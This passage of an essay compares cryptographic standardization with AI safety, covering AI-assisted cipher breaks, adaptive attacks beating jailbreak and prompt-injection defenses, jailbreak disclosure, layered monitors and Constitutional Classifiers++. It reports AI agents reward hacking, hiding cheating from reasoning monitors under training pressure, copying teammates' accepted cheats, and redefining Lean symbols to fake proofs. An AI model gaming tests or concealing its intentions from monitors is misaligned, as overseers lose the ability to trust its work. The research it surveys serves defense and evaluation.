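The benchmark also covers 142 schemes with few or no known practical attacks. At least one model broke 14 of them at full strength. Ten of those breaks came from bugs in the sample code, two from gaps in the written specification, and two from design flaws, one in SpoC and one in an encryption scheme called KINDI. KINDI's designers had left out a standard safety check because they had a proof that the scheme didn't need it. One step of the proof was wrong, and Claude Mythos 5 used the error to recover the secret key.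 Both schemes had gone through public NIST competitions, where apparently no one noticed the flaws.

In September 2026 China published the first-round candidates in its own competition, NGCC. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counted 104 public findings in the first three days. An AI-assisted search found code bugs on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second. The count includes both coding mistakes and broken designs, so it doesn't mean that 104 algorithms failed. But these results suggest that an organizer no longer has to wait a year for the first useful findings.

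### The November results on lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that NIST based on Kyber and Dilithium. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but eventually much more slowly than an exponential.

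The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers, organized as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment the same day. Several had received the results two weeks earlier. The group found no practical threat. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, and the group called the scale of the attack "galactic". Both standards use lattices made of fixed-size blocks, and their designers increase security by adding blocks. The new algorithm would matter most for designs that made the blocks bigger instead.

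The papers came with Lean proofs of 132 main statements, so a computer has checked every step. Readers still have to judge whether the formal statements match the papers' prose, but that is much less work than the month of checking for AES.

The other three papers raise confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. Anthropic also looked for better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems and found none, but it now has less confidence that structured lattices will hold up in the long run. The reviewers expect others to improve the attack, but they advise organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old standards with far fewer resources.

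The episode is probably the best available model of how a standards community should handle an alarming result. Readers got the attack, machine-checked proofs and independent experts' judgment on the same day, and users got specific advice.

### What "unbroken for ten years" is worth now

These results fit the view that an algorithm's age was only a stand-in for the effort spent attacking it. Seven-round AES lost 2.7 bits after 25 years of intense study, while HAWK, which dates from 2022 and had a handful of expert attackers, lost 42. The full version of LEA has gone unbroken for more than ten years, since it became public in 2013. Yet in what Anthropic describes as preliminary work, an attack on about half of the cipher went from impossible to trivial.

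A decade without a known break is therefore weaker evidence of security than it used to be for any design that few people studied. If a serious attempt takes a week and costs $100,000, the next attacker may put more effort into a design in a month than it has received in its whole life. This is especially true of the proprietary ciphers in industrial equipment and cheap devices.

The low cost of attacks also lets a new design earn confidence sooner. A sponsor with $10 million could pay for a hundred efforts the size of the one against HAWK before anyone used the design. A hundred runs of one model are not as good as a hundred independent experts, though, since the runs may all miss the same flaw. In the AES work, Claude's initial response was that there was nothing to find, and a researcher had to encourage it repeatedly to keep looking.

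Surviving attacks by today's models is also weak evidence of surviving attacks by next year's. Anthropic notes that a year earlier, language models could not attack even the most basic ciphers. A claim of strength would be more useful if it included a date, the models used and the money spent. "No better attack found with three leading models and $5 million by November 2026" is less impressive than "unbroken for ten years", but a buyer would learn more from it.

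Some defenders may not be able to make such a claim. The *CryptanalysisBench* team couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work, and it could use Mythos 5 only because it was collaborating with Anthropic's researchers. Public attack now depends partly on whom AI companies allow to use the models that are best at attacks.

### Defenses in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have been attacking one another's defenses for years, but few defenses have lasted long enough to build up a track record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the standard attack, which needs to calculate how small changes to an image affect the classifier's answer. Images that could fool the classifier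 still existed, but the attack could no longer find them. With adapted attacks, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Defense designers then began to test against adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defense, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 defenses they tried. The designers had generally attempted adaptive tests of their own, but people are not good at finding flaws in defenses they hope will work.

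Nasr and colleagues published a study of 12 defenses for language models in October 2025. By then, testing had if anything become weaker, because many designers just reran old jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues instead tested the defenses with four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as in the work on images. The second was a language model that learned through reinforcement which attempts worked best, and the third generated new attempts from the most successful earlier ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public contest.

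| Defense | Attack success in static or original tests | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching (extra instructions to the model) | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (training on known attacks) | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel (a hidden check for tampering) | near zero | every case tried |

Results for the other defenses were similar. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. They got past three of the four separate detectors in more than 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. On a selection of tasks attempted by both humans and the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans as a group succeeded every time.

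The static tests misled because designers often build a defense with the same kinds of attack that they later use to test it, so a good score may show only that the defense recognizes those attacks. People had also collected the attacks because they worked on older models without the defense. An attacker who met resistance would switch to others. Nasr and colleagues observe that defenses with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

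E in the formula was close to zero, because a test with a thousand old jailbreaks involves almost no effort directed at the defense itself, even though it looks like a thousand failed attacks. Most published defenses were therefore unexamined, and they usually failed the first serious examination.

The study has limits. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score after every attempt, which few companies would reveal. They also acknowledge that detectors can usefully stop unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic's monitors, which lasted five days against hundreds of people in February 2025, did considerably better than most of the 12 defenses in the study. But the studies from 2018, 2020 and 2025 all reached similar conclusions, and a standards body should give almost no weight to a defense's score in its designers'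 own tests.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than cipher designers do. HAWK wasn't protecting anyone's data when the attack on it was published, whereas a jailbreak for a deployed model can be used as soon as it appears, even by people who couldn't have found it themselves. Attackers also usually have to reach a commercial model through the company's service. If they don't know how the company's monitor works, they learn less from each failed attempt and are more likely to lose their account before they succeed.

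Nasr and colleagues roughly measured how much it helps when attackers don't know how a defense works. One of the 12 defenses they tested, MELON, runs a model twice and compares its actions, and it relies partly on the attacker not knowing what happens in the second run. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it. Secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks, which is useful but not enough, since about three-quarters still succeeded.

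Carlini, Athalye and colleagues would allow a defender only small secrets that are easy to replace. A monitor's exact threshold and current test prompts qualify, but the company's training method does not, because employees take it with them to other companies and outsiders can partly infer it from the monitor's behavior. A sensible standard would publish the training method and let each company keep its thresholds and test prompts secret.

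People who find an attack also have to decide whether to publish it. In 2008 NXP, which made the MIFARE chip, asked a Dutch court to stop researchers from publishing an attack on it. The judge refused, reasoning that any damage came from selling a flawed chip. Cryptographers now mostly warn the designers first and publish later, as Anthropic did with HAWK.

Google found a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet, with fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. In the spring of 2026, according to extrasmall0's blog post *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the method exists without revealing it. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that outsiders had worked out what Google was hiding by early June. The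 program for checking the proof may have helped, because people and their AI systems could use it to score their own attempts automatically.

Two months of secrecy mattered little here because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to use the method. For a jailbreak, two months could be enough time to retrain a monitor. But Google's experience suggests that once an attack is announced, its details may not stay secret for long, especially when others can use AI to search for it.

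### Reporting jailbreaks

People who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a real reporting channel. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept the company's grading under rules they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers from discussing a jailbreak without consent, even after the company has fixed it. It is also unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

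Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated response. Google has argued that such programs are unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

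Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible with a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks, set up after the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over the model's hacking abilities. Anyone can take part without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies what they find and publish it once the timing is agreed. The program doesn't pay them, and it covers only that kind of harm. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks.

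Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports year-round and publish its grading rules. Researchers would keep the exact prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify all affected companies at once and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people find and how long companies take to fix them.

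The model for reporting flaws in AI is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process. The tool's success depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, an organization that tests models for developers, so both have an interest in the outcome. Their complaints about secrecy are still convincing, but their comparison with software is a little optimistic. A patch for a software bug usually removes that bug, whereas a model that resists one version of a jailbreak may still be vulnerable to the next. It therefore makes sense to keep the exact prompts secret after a fix.

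The most valuable information for a standards body would be statistics on how often independent testers had defeated a technique and how much effort they had needed. With those statistics, it could retire a weak technique without publishing any working jailbreaks. Companies currently hold most of this information and have reasons to play it down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some weaknesses are visible only from inside a company. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"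 and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and it concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and even careful reading would not have corrected the mistake. This is only one case, but it is the kind of error that critics of secrecy expect.

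Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement on October 15. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

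These terms are much better than the nondisclosure agreements for jailbreaks. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they look at. Cryptography's accredited testing laboratories may be a closer match. They too see confidential designs and are paid by the companies they test, but they check products against a public standard that others have spent years attacking. METR's staff have no such standard, so they must judge both whether Anthropic is using its safeguards properly and whether the safeguards are any good.

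On the second question, six people with excellent access can't replace a large number of outsiders who are free to try anything. Readers of METR's review have to trust its account of evidence they can't examine, whereas anyone who doubts the HAWK result can download the attack, run it with a single command and check the key themselves.

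## Why safe parts can combine into an unsafe system

Even if competitions produced an approved monitor, refusal method and reward model, a developer would still have to combine them in one system. The proposal's fourth premise is that sound parts stay sound when combined. The designers of early web encryption assumed this about a cipher and an authentication code, and engineers were still fixing the resulting flaws two decades later.

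### Three ways to join a cipher and an authentication code

A cipher hides a message but doesn't stop an attacker from altering it. To detect alterations, the sender uses a second secret key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), from the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The sender can encrypt and authenticate in three obvious orders, and the cryptographer Nadia Heninger gives an example of a well-known protocol for each.

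| Order | What the sender transmits | Protocol | Safe with any secure cipher and MAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt-and-MAC | The encrypted message, plus a tag on the original message | SSH | No |
| MAC-then-encrypt | The message and its tag, encrypted together | TLS 1.2 | No |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | The encrypted message, plus a tag on the encrypted message | IPsec | Yes |

The answers in the last column come from Bellare and Namprempre's *Authenticated Encryption* (2000). They assumed that the cipher is secure in the chosen-plaintext game and that nobody can forge the MAC's tags, then proved each "yes" and gave a counterexample for each "no".

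Encrypt-and-MAC fails because a MAC only has to prevent forgery, not keep the message secret. Most MACs give the same message the same tag every time, so an eavesdropper can recognize a repeated message by its tag, however good the cipher is.

The trouble with MAC-then-encrypt is less obvious. Krawczyk's *The order of encryption and authentication for protecting communications* (2001) describes a cipher with perfect secrecy that becomes insecure when used this way. The cipher writes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then scrambles the result with a random key of the same length. An attacker who can't read anything can still flip both bits of a pair. If the pair stood for 1, flipping turns 01 into 10 or 10 into 01, so the receiver still reads a 1 and the tag still matches. If the pair stood for 0, flipping turns 00 into 11, which has no meaning, and the receiver rejects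 the message. The attacker learns one bit of a password at each login by watching whether the receiver accepts the message.

With Encrypt-then-MAC, the receiver checks the tag before decrypting anything. It discards every altered message unread, so its reaction reveals nothing about the contents.

Krawczyk also proved that MAC-then-encrypt is safe with certain kinds of cipher, including cipher-block chaining (CBC), and concluded that web encryption as people then used it was safe. The proof did not cover padding, the filler added to make a message a whole number of blocks long.

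### Padding oracles in web encryption

In CBC mode, the sender mixes each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. If an attacker flips bits in one encrypted block, the same bits will be flipped in the next block when it is decrypted. The sender also pads the last block in a fixed pattern, such as one byte with the value 1 or two bytes with the value 2. In TLS, the sender computed the tag, added the padding, then encrypted everything. The receiver had to reverse these steps, so it looked at the padding before it could check the tag.

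*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that attackers could exploit this. If the receiver reacts differently to bad padding than to a bad tag, an attacker can send altered copies of an encrypted block until the padding is valid, which reveals the last byte of the block. The attacker then repeats the process for each earlier byte. With eight-byte blocks, this takes about 1,024 attempts per block on average and doesn't require the key. A receiver that reveals whether the padding is valid is called a padding oracle.

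TLS 1.0 had separate error messages for the two failures, but it ended the session after either one. An attacker therefore got only one wrong guess per session, and Vaudenay didn't consider the attack very practical there. He found that much the same attack still worked when data was encrypted two or three times in CBC mode. SSH used an order that is unsafe in general, but it resisted the attack because its tag covered the padding.

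Engineers responded by making the two errors look alike. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson announced Lucky Thirteen, an attack that told them apart by timing. For certain message lengths, the receiver took a few hundred processor cycles longer to reject one kind of bad message than another. An attacker on the same local network could recover a block from about 2^23 sessions, and from far fewer if part of the text was known. Software was vulnerable even if it correctly followed the TLS specification, including its advice on avoiding padding attacks. A 2011 paper co-written by Paterson had proved this part of TLS secure, assuming attackers couldn't tell why a message had failed to decrypt. The proof was correct, but real systems didn't meet its assumption.

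The POODLE attack on SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS, followed a year later. In SSL 3.0, the receiver checked only the last byte of the padding, and the authentication tag did not cover the padding. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, showed that an attacker could replace the padding block with a copy of another encrypted block, such as one containing part of a login cookie. The receiver would accept the result about once in 256 tries, and each acceptance revealed one byte of the copied block. A 20-character cookie would take about 5,000 requests.

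TLS had replaced SSL 3.0 nearly 15 years before the POODLE attack, and browsers and servers had a sound method of agreeing on the newest version both supported. But some servers handled it badly, so browsers retried failed connections with older versions. ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014) explains that an attacker could deliberately cause a few failures to push both sides back to SSL 3.0. None of these attacks broke the cipher itself.

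Knowing the right order isn't always enough, either. An ISO standard for authenticated encryption chose Encrypt-then-MAC, citing Bellare and Namprempre. In 2014, *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, by Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton, pointed out that the standard's tag did not cover the starting value that CBC mixes into the first block. An attacker could change that value, and with it chosen bits of the first block, without invalidating the tag. The ISO committee had relied on a true theorem about a slightly different kind of cipher. The paper also examined 160 ways of combining a MAC with the kind of cipher the standard used. Eight were always secure with strong guarantees, two were secure with weaker guarantees, two were left unsettled, and the other 148 were meaningless or wrong.

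Cryptographers now mostly avoid the problem by standardizing the combination. AlFardan and Paterson recommended moving to algorithms such as AES-GCM, which encrypts and authenticates in one operation, so protocol designers don't have to choose which to do first.

### What universal composability costs

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) aims for a guarantee that holds in any surroundings. It compares a protocol with an imagined, perfectly trustworthy service that does the same job, such as delivering messages secretly. The protocol is universally composable if no outside program can distinguish the real protocol under attack from the ideal service with a simulated attacker, even if the program chooses all the inputs, sees all the outputs and cooperates with the attacker throughout.

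The definition is demanding because the outside program stands for everything else that might be running at the same time. If a protocol meets it, designers can prove a large system secure as if it used the ideal service, then substitute the real protocol without redoing the proof.

This guarantee isn't always available. A commitment protocol is a digital sealed envelope that lets one party fix a value now and reveal it later. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties cannot have a universally composable commitment protocol if they start with only a way to communicate. They need outside help, such as a random string that both trust. Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2004) note in *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-up Assumptions* that nearly any task can have this guarantee without such help if most participants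 are honest. They also prove broad limits on what two parties can do without it when neither can count on the other's honesty.

### The arithmetic of layers

AI developers often respond to a weak safeguard by adding another, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards miss the same things.

Suppose a developer runs three monitors and blocks a message if any of them flags it. Each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss an attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose they share a blind spot that covers 5% of attacks. For n monitors with miss rate m and a shared blind spot of size s, and otherwise independent errors, the combined miss rate is

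s + (1 − s) × ((m − s)/(1 − s))^n

With these numbers it is 5.01%, about fifty times as high as in the independent case. Adding seven more monitors of the same kind would lower it only to 5%.

Each monitor's own test would show a 10% miss rate in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from separate certificates which case applies. Testing all three monitors on the same 1,000 attacks would distinguish the cases, because about one attack would get past all three in the first case and about 50 in the second. This result would hold only for attackers who choose their attacks at random, since someone who finds the blind spot will send every attack through it. False alarms also add up. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the three together could block up to 3%.

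In 2017, Warren He and four co-authors tested three combined defenses for image classifiers. Two consisted of parts designed to work together, and the third combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately. An adaptive attacker fooled all three combinations with only small changes to the images. The result shows that combining different defenses isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out a strong combination of better parts, because the parts tested were weak to begin with.

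### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best evidence that layers can help comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026 as the successor to the monitors it had invited the public to attack in 2025. Its first layer is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

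This is a cascade, so its miss rates combine differently from those of three monitors side by side. The second layer receives only what the first passes on, so an attack succeeds if either layer misses it. Two layers that each independently miss 10% would together miss 19%. But a cascade can have fewer false alarms, because a flag from the first layer only triggers a closer look. Anthropic therefore set the probe to escalate readily. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, roughly a hundred times as many as the whole system would have refused.

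Anthropic compared four designs by paying people to attack them. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the earlier pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair, one classifier for prompts and one for answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
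| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the last design, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic reports in a shorter account that this design adds about 1% to the computation, a small fraction of what the first version added, and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

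The savings are clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Still, the design did not sacrifice security to achieve the savings.

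Anthropic's explanation for the result fits the arithmetic. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to a classifier also helped more than adding a second classifier, even though all of them were trained on much the same data. This is probably because the probe takes the model's internal activity as input, while the classifiers take text. The errors are still far from independent, and Anthropic measured them on old attacks that nobody had designed to fool both layers at once.

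Other layered pipelines have failed under determined attack, including some whose layers had each done well when tested separately. A standard that required only "at least three layers" would therefore guarantee very little.

### Techniques that weaken one another

A monitor that only reads and blocks can at worst be redundant, but training changes the model, so other techniques that worked before may no longer work.

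The clearest case involves monitors that read a model's reasoning. In 2025 Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI found that such a monitor could catch a coding model reward hacking, that is, passing the tests by cheating instead of solving the problem. An obvious next step is to penalize the model in training whenever the monitor finds an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which left the monitor little to detect.

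The monitor had in effect become a reward model, and training exploited its errors as it does with any reward model. Penalizing only the model's actions, not its reasoning, may not avoid the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Mitrani Hadida and co-authors in which penalties on final actions also led to concealed cheating, which carried over to new tasks. A developer could therefore combine an approved monitor with an approved training method and get less protection than the monitor gave alone. Preventing this requires a rule about what training may use, and developers have sometimes broken such rules by accident.

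Later training can accidentally weaken a model's refusal training. Qi and co-authors found that after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular and harmless collection of instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%. Nothing in the new data rewarded the model for continuing to refuse. Mixing in some refusals reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Qi and other co-authors later found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which helps to explain why a little further training can undo so much of it.

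So order matters here too. A developer who finishes with refusal training can test the resulting model, but cannot test the effect of any training a customer adds later.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Combining copies of the same model can also change how they behave. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to either submit correct code and fail the test or report the fault.

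When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

Vaid considers two explanations. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. The other is that the record shows agents a method that works. Both probably contribute, because copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

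In an experiment relevant to layered safeguards, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, almost always labeled as rejected. The reviewer blocked bad code but left the example where other agents could find it. A developer could fix this by hiding rejected work, but testing the reviewer by itself would not have revealed the need.

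Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Each network had one planted agent that cheated persistently. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the rate stayed at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so contagion depends heavily on the task.

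The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against reading this as a ranking of companies, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of the experiments used a single model, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

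The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside a controlled experiment, in which agents wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. Lean correctly verified a proof of the wrong statement, and a filter meant to stop such tricks blocked only four commands. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

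Real incidents make it hard to tell how much of the cheating agents picked up from each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in one case, agents probably found the message board where others were sharing exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat.

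### Prospects for a composition theorem

Nobody appears to have proved that useful alignment techniques keep their strength when developers combine them. It is easy to prove, however, that a system that blocks whatever any of its monitors flags will miss no more attacks than its best monitor would miss alone on the same traffic. Three monitors that each miss 10% will together miss at most 10%, however much their errors overlap. This guarantee holds only while the traffic stays the same, so it no longer applies if the developer trains the model against one of the monitors or if agents learn from one another's blocked attempts.

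A stronger theorem, in the style of universal composability, would need a description of the ideal service. That is easy to write for secret messages, but the ideal monitor would be a perfect judge of harm, the same oracle we lack when we try to define a break. Ball and colleagues also prove that no efficient filter can protect every possible model, so a composition theorem would have to be limited to a specified class of models.

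The honest-majority results don't transfer easily either, because they require most participants to stay honest whatever the others do. In Vaid's teams, most agents were honest until they saw a single cheat accepted. Copies of one model may also behave so similarly that a hundred of them are closer to one participant than to a hundred.

Restrictions that don't depend on the model's judgment have better prospects. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors built CaMeL, in which a model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program and enforces rules about where each piece of data may go. An email with hidden instructions can still mislead a model that summarizes it, but it can't add a step to the program. Like file permissions, these guarantees can survive combination with other software because ordinary code enforces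 them. They restrict actions such as sending a document to a stranger, but they don't ensure that a summary is honest.

For everything else, a standards body would have to approve whole combinations, as cryptographers did with AES-GCM. Five approved reward models, five refusal methods and five monitors make 125 combinations, even on a single base model. Testing each with the 1,700 hours of attacks that Constitutional Classifiers++ received would take about 100 person-years, so the body could realistically approve only a handful.

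## Implementation errors and interfaces that resist misuse

Even if a standards body approved a few whole combinations, ordinary developers would still have to code, configure and run them, and the fourth premise requires the protection to survive those steps. Cryptographers know a good deal about what goes wrong at this stage because researchers have counted the mistakes.

### Where cryptographic software fails

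In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) collected 337 flaws from January 2011 to May 2014 that were tagged "Cryptographic Issues" in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of reported software flaws. They excluded 68, mostly bugs that could crash a program without weakening its cryptography, and sorted the other 269 by where the mistake was.

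Only 46 of the 269 vulnerabilities, or 17%, were in cryptographic libraries, and seven of those were in the code for a primitive. The other 223 were in applications. In 79 cases the application sent, stored or logged sensitive data without encrypting it. In 42 it didn't properly check a website's certificate, and in 35 it used a weak cipher. In another 25, the programmers had written the secret key into the program, where anyone with a copy could find it.

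Test vectors catch most mistakes in primitives, but Lazar and colleagues describe one that got through. The password-hashing program crypt_blowfish mishandled characters outside the basic English set, which made some passwords easier to crack. The program passed its tests because the test vectors contained only basic English characters. Much the same bug had appeared in 1996, and it appeared again in another program in 2012.

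The 17% leaves out many library flaws, because a library can leak a key through a bug that has nothing to do with cryptography. *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) counted every kind of flaw in the widely used libraries. Mistakes in cryptographic design or implementation accounted for 27.5%, and side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing, for another 19.4%. In libraries written in C and C++, memory-handling errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws. An earlier version of the study, *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), found that attackers could exploit the median flaw for 4.18 years before a fix came out.

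Application programmers make mistakes on a much larger scale. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that checks apps against six basic rules, such as not using a constant key. Of the 11,748 apps analyzed, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

The most common violation was ECB mode, the block-by-block encryption that fails the chosen-plaintext game. The tool found it in 7,656 apps. In 5,656 of them, the programmers had named a cipher, such as AES, but no mode, and the library had used ECB by default. A safer default would have helped a great deal, but 62% of the apps would still have failed even if ECB had not existed, because only 3,033 broke the ECB rule and no other.

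Egele and colleagues also followed one open-source password manager through two years of changes. Its developer was clearly trying to get the encryption right, but began with ECB, then moved to a better mode but gave it a fixed starting value. The next version used random starting values, but took them from a generator that isn't meant for cryptography.

The 88% figure may overstate the problem. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner et al., 2022) points out that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps had not examined whether the findings were valid or how severe they were. Other researchers reverse-engineered 28 apps flagged by the tool Crylogger and found 14 vulnerable to attack, according to Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*. Even if only half of the 88% were vulnerable, that would be a very poor result for apps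 built on sound ciphers.

### Heartbleed

One of the most damaging memory errors was in OpenSSL. TLS has an optional feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL used the stated length without checking it. An attacker could send an empty message, state a length of 65,535 bytes, and get back about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the server's memory. This might include passwords or the server's private key, and the attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary.

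OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012 and fixed it on April 7, 2014, by discarding any message whose stated length exceeded its actual length. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable when the news broke. Validation didn't help, because OpenSSL's FIPS mode had no effect on the heartbeat code, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, an account by Codenomicon, one of the two teams that found the flaw.

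Many website operators then got the repair wrong. An attacker might already have copied a site's private key, so the operator had to replace the key as well as install the fix. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

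### What happens when a nonce repeats

Besides better testing, one response to such mistakes is to design the algorithm so that a likely mistake does little harm. The best example concerns the nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key.

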